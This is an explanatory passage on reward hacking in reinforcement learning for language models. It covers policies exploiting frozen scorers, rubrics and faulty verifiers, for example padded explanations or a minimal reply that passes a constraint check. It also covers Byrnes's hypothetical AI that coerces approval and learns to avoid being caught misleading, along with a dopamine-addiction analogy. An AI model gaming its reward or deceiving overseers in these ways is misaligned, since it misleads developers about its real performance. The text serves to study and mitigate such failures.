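The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy on this set peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had gone through all the problems once, and then collapsed. The model had begun to respond to every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. When all the answers to a question are the same, the vote is unanimous and every answer earns the full reward.

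This failure goes further than the worked example, in which the most common answer stays the same. He et al. prove that training converges on the most common answer if that answer doesn't change. Their proof can't cover the end of the DAPO run, where the most common answer to most questions must have changed.

In 2026, He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They tried five rewards based on votes or confidence and tuned the batch size, the KL penalty and other settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the same 17,000 problems.

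The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Rewards based on average uncertainty led it to repeat predictable phrases. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

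The starting model also made a large difference. In one comparison, a base model's rewards had almost stopped matching the truth by step 200, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Developers might therefore use a short run without labels to choose a model for a longer run with labels, though seven models is a small sample.

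Training stayed stable for 600 steps on sets of 32 or 128 questions, but went wrong on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is because small sets soon run out of disagreements. Once all the answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward, and the model stops changing. A large set keeps producing new disagreements, which the model can easily settle by giving every question the same answer. This may be why test-time training, which often uses only 30 or 40 questions, has looked more stable than training on large datasets.

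### Frozen labels and frozen scorers

Two of these experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about whether a self-generated signal should stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. Around the hundredth update, the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the policy.

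Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every question in advance, stored the winning answers as labels, and trained the policy on those. They found that training on these fixed labels was much more stable than training on votes from the changing policy, and the results were about as good.

One experiment froze a scorer, and the other froze a list of answers used as labels. The frozen scorer scored whatever the policy wrote, so the policy could exploit it like any frozen reward model. Some of the stored labels were wrong, and the policy would learn those mistakes, but it could not raise its reward by writing "7" every time.

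Letting the scorer change doesn't solve the problem in the long run either. Zhao and colleagues saw no exploitation in their tests, but self-certainty was among the rewards that declined in He and colleagues' longer experiments.

### The model as its own judge

In an older approach, the model judges its own answers. Zhao and colleagues cite the self-rewarding language models of Yuan and others (2024) as an example. According to Zuo and colleagues, such work mainly concerned following open-ended instructions. Kimi K2's critic later combined self-judgement with corrections from tasks that a program could check.

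A judge's verdict measures whether the model approves of an answer when asked. The verdict can be informative if checking an answer is easier than finding one. In the number game Countdown, a player might have to make 29 from 3, 5 and 8. Finding 3 × 8 + 5 takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

He and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, using the models' own verdicts as rewards. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. In a further test, the accuracy of a model already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

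He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because it relies on the gap between solving and checking. A program that does the arithmetic would be external in a stronger sense, since it can't make the policy's mistakes. The base model also learned with one wording of the request to check an answer but failed with another.

### Written rubrics

Nobody can check a letter of condolence with one multiplication and one addition. Developers increasingly handle such tasks with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

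reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for condolence letters gives a weight of 2 to naming the person who died, 1 to offering practical help and 1 to staying under 200 words. A warm letter that omits only the offer of help scores 3/4. A letter that meets all three criteria but also includes a question about the inheritance gets the full score of 1, because the rubric's author didn't think to forbid that.

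A policy trained against a rubric can exploit it by persuading the judge that it has met a criterion when it hasn't, or by meeting every criterion and neglecting everything else. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found both problems, and the second remained even with a strong model as the judge. A panel of three leading models compared answers from a model trained on medical questions with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but judges of the same kind preferred the original on 78.4% when comparing overall quality without it.

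Since the judges were equally capable in both comparisons, the rubric probably caused the reversal, rather than careless marking. But the overall judgements also came from language models, and Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that rewards from an AI judge inherit its blind spots. A panel of doctors might have found a smaller or larger difference.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge a known bias so that they can study its errors separately. They can then see when a policy begins to exploit that bias, which is hard to tell with an ordinary judge because it has several unknown biases.

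*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family also marks the policy's answers, and the researchers measure how often it rejects a criterion that the training judge accepted. They point out that this judge "is not ground truth". If both judges use the same rubric, neither will take marks off for the question about the inheritance. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training, which could help with missing criteria if the repair finds them.

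Baldo and colleagues prefer to keep a reward model trained on human choices, because people can often recognise a good reply without being able to list what makes it good. But they also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly with each other when rating chatbot replies, even with a shared rubric.

### How many outside labels are enough?

A small number of labels can be enough to show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them to find the peak before the collapse. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was still close to its best. With 174 problems and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so a set of this size will reveal a collapse but could easily miss a slow decline.

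Labels can also guide the training. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of labelled and unlabelled mathematics problems. The table gives its average accuracy on six tests, with the two middle values calculated from the reported differences.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best existing method | 38.3% |
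| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply combined | 40.0% |
| The same 4,000, using TraPO | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 labelled problems worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones. Simply adding unlabelled problems to the labelled ones helped very little. But with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO did better on every test than a model trained on 45,000 labelled ones, using about 9% as many labels.

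TraPO uses the labelled problems to estimate which votes are reliable. It records how the model's success rate on them changes during training, then selects unlabelled problems where agreement with the vote changes similarly. Similarity is the cosine between the two records, which is 1 when either record is a positive multiple of the other. If success on the labelled problems goes from 20% to 40% to 80%, an unlabelled problem where agreement falls from 80% to 40% to 20% has a similarity of only 0.57, and TraPO would probably leave it out.

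A wrong answer can also gain votes steadily. In the first worked example, agreement on "12" rose from 40% to 57% to 84% over three rounds. That pattern has a similarity of 0.98 whether or not 12 is right. TraPO's results suggest that its selection method helps on average, but the method can't guarantee that a particular vote is correct.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) addresses which problems are worth labelling when there is money for only a few. Labelling only those on which the model's answers disagree most would miss any mistake on which they all agree, so some labels should go to randomly chosen problems where the vote was unanimous. If 10% of the unanimous votes are wrong, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

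These numbers come from mathematics, where the right answer to a problem stays right whatever the policy writes, so the same thousand labels can correct the policy at every step. A human preference between two letters of condolence covers only those two letters. For tasks like writing these letters, the number of labels needed depends on how far the policy will move, so a developer can't settle it in advance.

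## What if the ground truth is wrong or can be captured?

Correction makes an evaluator match its ground-truth signal, even where the signal is wrong. Suppose people compare a confident but wrong answer to a history question with a hesitant but correct one. They can't check the facts, and each has a 70% chance of preferring the confident answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits their choices scores the wrong answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

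Extra labels make this worse. With five labels, there is a 16% chance that most favour the right answer, but with 500 there is almost no chance. Relabelling the policy's new answers doesn't help if the same people judge them, because a policy trained on their preferences will write more confident mistakes for them to approve.

### Drugs that imitate a surprise

Addictive drugs may corrupt an animal's teaching signal more directly, since most of them raise dopamine in the brain. A sweet bun stops producing a burst of dopamine once the child fully expects it. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that a drug keeps producing the burst however much the animal expects it, because the drug acts on the dopamine system chemically. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* describes the result as a prediction error that learning can't cancel. The value of anything associated with the drug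 keeps rising, and the animal seeks the drug even when a better reward is available.

A prediction error that learning cannot cancel does more damage than an exaggerated reward. The table uses a learning rate of 0.2 and compares a bun worth 1, a reward that the signal overstates as 1.5, and a simplified version of Redish's drug. The drug adds 0.5 to the prediction error and keeps it from ever falling below 0.5.

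| Experiences | Value of the bun | Value of the overstated reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 2.51 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.51 |

The overstated reward ends up with a value that is wrong but stable, while the drug's value has no limit.

Some evidence fits the model. *Disordered gambling* reports that in animals taking cocaine, dopamine rises both at the cue and when the drug arrives, whereas with a fully expected natural reward, it would rise only at the cue. Results in people have been less clear.

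Blocking is a stricter test of Redish's model. If a tone already predicts a drug, the model says the drug should still produce an error of at least 0.5 when a light accompanies the tone. The light should then gain value on every trial, so the tone should never block learning about it. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this with cocaine and found that blocking did occur. This counts against the strong form of the model, in which the drug always seems better than expected, but cocaine could still distort learning in a more limited way.

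The result is puzzling because artificial bursts of dopamine did overcome blocking in an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues. Timing might explain the difference, since those bursts lasted one second and coincided with the sugar water, whereas a drug's effects last longer.

The model also mispredicts the effect of punishment. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* notes that earlier computational models predict that harm immediately after drug use never deters an animal, even when it has just started taking the drug. In experiments, animals become insensitive to such harm only after taking a drug for a long time. The paper instead proposes a model with several levels of decision-making. Abstract levels control early drug use and respond quickly to punishment, while lower levels slowly develop a preference for the drug that punishment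 no longer changes. This model also allows blocking.

*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* says that unpredictable rewards might have some of the same effect as drugs because they never stop producing prediction errors. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, however, the good and bad surprises from an unpredictable reward cancel out, so its learned value doesn't climb forever. The review also holds that prediction errors alone can't explain why people relapse after months or years without a drug, and that a theory of motivation is needed as well.

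### Programs that reward the wrong answers

A program that checks answers can't be drugged or flattered, but it may check the wrong thing. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added constraints, such as using exactly five numbers. A program can count the numbers but can't tell whether the answer is any good. For one such request, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check. Three language models rated how well the reply answered the request and gave it an average of 2 out of 10. DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint averaged 9.33.

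The researchers then trained five versions of smaller models using the program's verdicts as the reward. On average, the share of responses that satisfied the constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while their quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Another language model rated the quality, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but quality fell in all five cases.

The remedy adds a bonus when the answer is fairly likely under the starting model, given the request without its constraints. The bonus needs an upper limit because rewarding likelihood alone led the policy to repeat predictable phrases. With the limit, constraint satisfaction rose to only 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6.

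Whether a flaw matters depends on how it changes the ranking of answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with an exact ground truth. A model had to name which of ten features of a situation had led a computer's access rules to allow or block an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out the correct reasons for each one.

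The exact reward combines precision, the share of named features that mattered, with recall, the share of the deciding features that the explanation named:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three features decide a case. An explanation that names only those three gets a score of 1. An explanation that also names five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.55. One of the faulty verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it gave both explanations full marks.

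Before training, the researchers gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score started at 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
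|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, ignoring the reasons | 50% | 0.71 |

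Another verifier used an outdated copy of the rules and scored the trained model more than 0.3 too low. The model still reached 0.88 and 0.84, because training compares answers with each other and the outdated verifier usually ranked them correctly.

The harmful verifiers failed in different ways. The one that checked only whether the named features were enough trained the model to name seven or eight. By the end, it gave a score of 0.94 when the true score was 0.67, so a developer would have thought training was going well. Random misreadings did similar damage, but the reported score was lower than the true one. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

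Unlike the fixed examples that Huang and colleagues used, Arunkumar and colleagues' preliminary test included padded explanations, the trick the policy later learned. In ten repeat runs with other models and settings, the verifier that ignored padding always lowered the model's accuracy, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, so their test may predict the kind of failure better than its size.

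### Why the training record can't reveal the fault

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't, in general, detect a faulty verifier by studying the training data if all the feedback in the data comes from that verifier. Two worlds could have the same questions, answers and verdicts, even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so the two worlds produce identical records. Any test of those records would therefore flag the verifier as faulty equally often in both worlds.

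The reward can rise in both worlds while correctness falls in one of them. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

correct answers = accepted answers × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Correct answers can become less common even as the verifier accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 50% to 70%, correct answers fall from 30% to 27% of the total. Wrong answers also have more influence on the next update when they make up more of what the verifier accepts. Whether training improves correctness can depend on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a small simulation, correctness improved when 10% were wrong at first, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were.

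Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a tempting hint with the last two digits right but the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The researchers then checked accepted answers against their true labels during training. Their method makes the mistakes they find less likely, after removing any part of the update that would slow the rise in acceptance. The probability that the mistakes lose therefore goes to correct answers. Test accuracy was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited only a quarter.

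The auditors must be able to detect errors that the verifier missed. For the history question, a second group of people who couldn't check the facts would approve the same confidently stated mistake. A historian with access to the records could correct it, even if she only had time to check some of the answers.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Better checking can remove known faults, but Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to find others. In August 2025 he described a hypothetical AI that, like an animal in his theory, keeps learning both what the world is like and what to want. Continued correction pulls the AI's desires towards whatever its reward function actually rewards, a problem he calls *over-sculpting*. If people's approval is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap their families to force them to approve.

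The obvious response is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point while it goes on learning facts. Developers already use early stopping to keep a model from learning the noise in its data, on the grounds that it learns the simple, true pattern first. Byrnes doubts that good desires are also learned first. An agent that lies will get a bad reaction only when someone notices, so he expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before it learns "don't mislead people". Both rules require a model of what the other person believes, so the honest one isn't obviously simpler. Stopping early could then preserve a bad desire that was there from the first update.

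Stopping also causes problems, which he calls *under-sculpting*. The smaller problem is that the agent's final desires depend on its history. Two agents with the same reward function could end up wanting different things because they had different experiences before the updates stopped.

Byrnes thinks the larger problem is that the concepts behind a desire continue to change. If developers give an agent a strong desire for human flourishing and then fix it in place, the agent will still learn new things about people and meet cases where the usual signs of flourishing conflict. It might have to decide, for example, whether to try to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person could imagine the outcomes and consult her own emotional reactions. The agent wouldn't have those reactions, and might decide in a way nobody intended.

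Byrnes warns that people find it hard to take this problem seriously, because "flourishing" partly means "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they draw on all their moral feelings, so the concept seems to extend reliably.

One reader of his essay objected that the two names suggest a safe middle ground between the two problems, when an agent could have both at once. It might exploit one flaw in its reward while its other desires drift.

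### Can learned concepts extend well enough?

Others think AI systems could get good values from what they learn about human culture. Byrnes associates one version of this view with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The commenter who traced much of human morality to culture argued similarly in reply to the essay, and pointed out that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions. Their intuitions come from human writing and from training on written principles, not from innate social instincts.

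The commenter added that concern for all of humanity, as in utilitarianism, spread through argument and culture, and that some people now feel it deeply. People may also be poor at extending their values to new circumstances. An ancient Egyptian would probably find much of modern morality wrong, and it is hard to say who should judge between the two moralities.

Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine in this respect, and he credits this mostly to their imitation of human writing. He expects reinforcement learning to have more influence over time, and eventually a different kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. He also denies that current models have faced a real test, since questions about strange futures aren't new to them. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

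He replies that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, for instance by copying those they admire. An AI without such drives could understand human values without adopting them. Even so, he told the commenter that his own thinking about part of the problem might have been wrong.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of AI to expect, so the behaviour of current models can't fully settle it. Researchers could learn more by training models on writing that leaves out a moral question entirely, then comparing the models' answers with those of people who have thought about it.

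### Learning only from approved experiences

Some updates could also continue while others pause. Byrnes once thought that such pauses helped explain human compassion, but in July 2026 he added that they are not central to where kindness comes from. He gives a simpler example: he has never tried cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. His current desires keep him away from a signal that would change them. An AI could do the same, and whether that was good or bad would depend on whether its desires were good.

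Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned this idea into a working method. In one of their games, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom pays a bonus of 5. The agent first trains in a version without the fault, where it learns to value moving the box up. When it later steps on the faulty cell, the method proceeds as follows:

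1. It compares the reward with what the agent's learned reward model predicted, and continues only if they differ noticeably.
2. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It uses the agent's present evaluator, held fixed, to score how each copy would behave.
4. It lets the agent learn from the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

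The copy that learned about the bonus keeps returning to the faulty cell and pushes the box down. The current evaluator gives this behaviour a low score, so the agent discards the experience. If the bonus is at the top instead, where collecting it doesn't interfere with the task, the agent accepts the experience and learns from it.

Looking ahead is essential, because a version that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent the exploit. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its evaluator had already learned to value the bonus. Rejecting every surprising reward also worked poorly, because the agent missed useful lessons.

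Agents trained with the method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, which were four simple games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Agents that learned from every observed reward exploited the faults in it. The method's extra calculations made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

A frozen reward model did surprisingly well in the same tests, matching training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The researchers fitted it to the early, fault-free data, then let the policy and critic learn from its scores without screening. They froze it because they expected a reward model that kept learning without screening to learn the bonus too, but they don't report a separate run to test this.

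The frozen model failed badly in a game where the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, but crossing it loses points only when a supervisor is present. In nine of ten runs, it did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, apparently because the reward model hadn't fully captured the penalty. The screened agent avoided the forbidden cell. In the remaining task, the comparison wasn't fair because screening relied on an accurate model of the world that the frozen version couldn't use.

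Freezing therefore worked when the reward model was already right, and screening helped when it needed to learn more. But screening depends on the agent's early values. Without any fault-free training, the screened agent exploited the bonus just as an ordinary agent did. An evaluator that had already learned to value a misleading reward would approve experiences that led to more of that reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent keeps circling to collect boosts and never finishes the course.

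They also prove a limit on the harm from one decision. If the evaluator's estimate of each copy's true performance is off by at most ε, accepting an experience can lower the forecast performance by at most 2ε. For example, if ε is 3 points, the method will always reject an experience that would lower it by more than 6 points, but might accept one that would lower it by 5. The limit applies to each decision separately, so several small losses could still add up.

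The experiment also showed a small version of Byrnes's problem with changing concepts. When the researchers increased the number of supervisors in the game from one to ten, the agent rejected harmful experiences less consistently. Only the game's appearance had changed, but the networks' reward predictions became much less accurate. Preserving an evaluator's values is therefore not enough if it can't apply them accurately in a new setting.

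### When more correction helps

A faulty signal can still improve an evaluator that is further from the truth. Suppose an answer's true quality is 5 and a reward model scores it 2, an error of 3. The table shows what happens if each correction moves the score a fifth of the way toward the signal.

| Signal | Score after three corrections | Score after many | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
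| 6 | 4.0 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 9 | 4 |

A signal of 2 matches the reward model's mistaken score, so correction changes nothing. This can happen when the people checking an answer are fooled in the same way as those who first rated it. A signal of 6 is also wrong, but correction still helps because 6 is closer to the truth than the original score. With a signal of 9, the first three corrections bring the score closer to the truth, and every later one moves it further away. Stopping after the third would be best, but only someone who knew the true quality could tell when to stop.

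Errors in the ranking matter more during training than errors in a single score. If the signal overrates only confident mistakes, the policy will learn to make them, and each new round of labels will overrate them again. Before paying for more labels of the same kind, a developer should have someone with better information check some of the highest-scoring answers. If these are worse than lower-scoring ones, the developer needs to fix the signal first.
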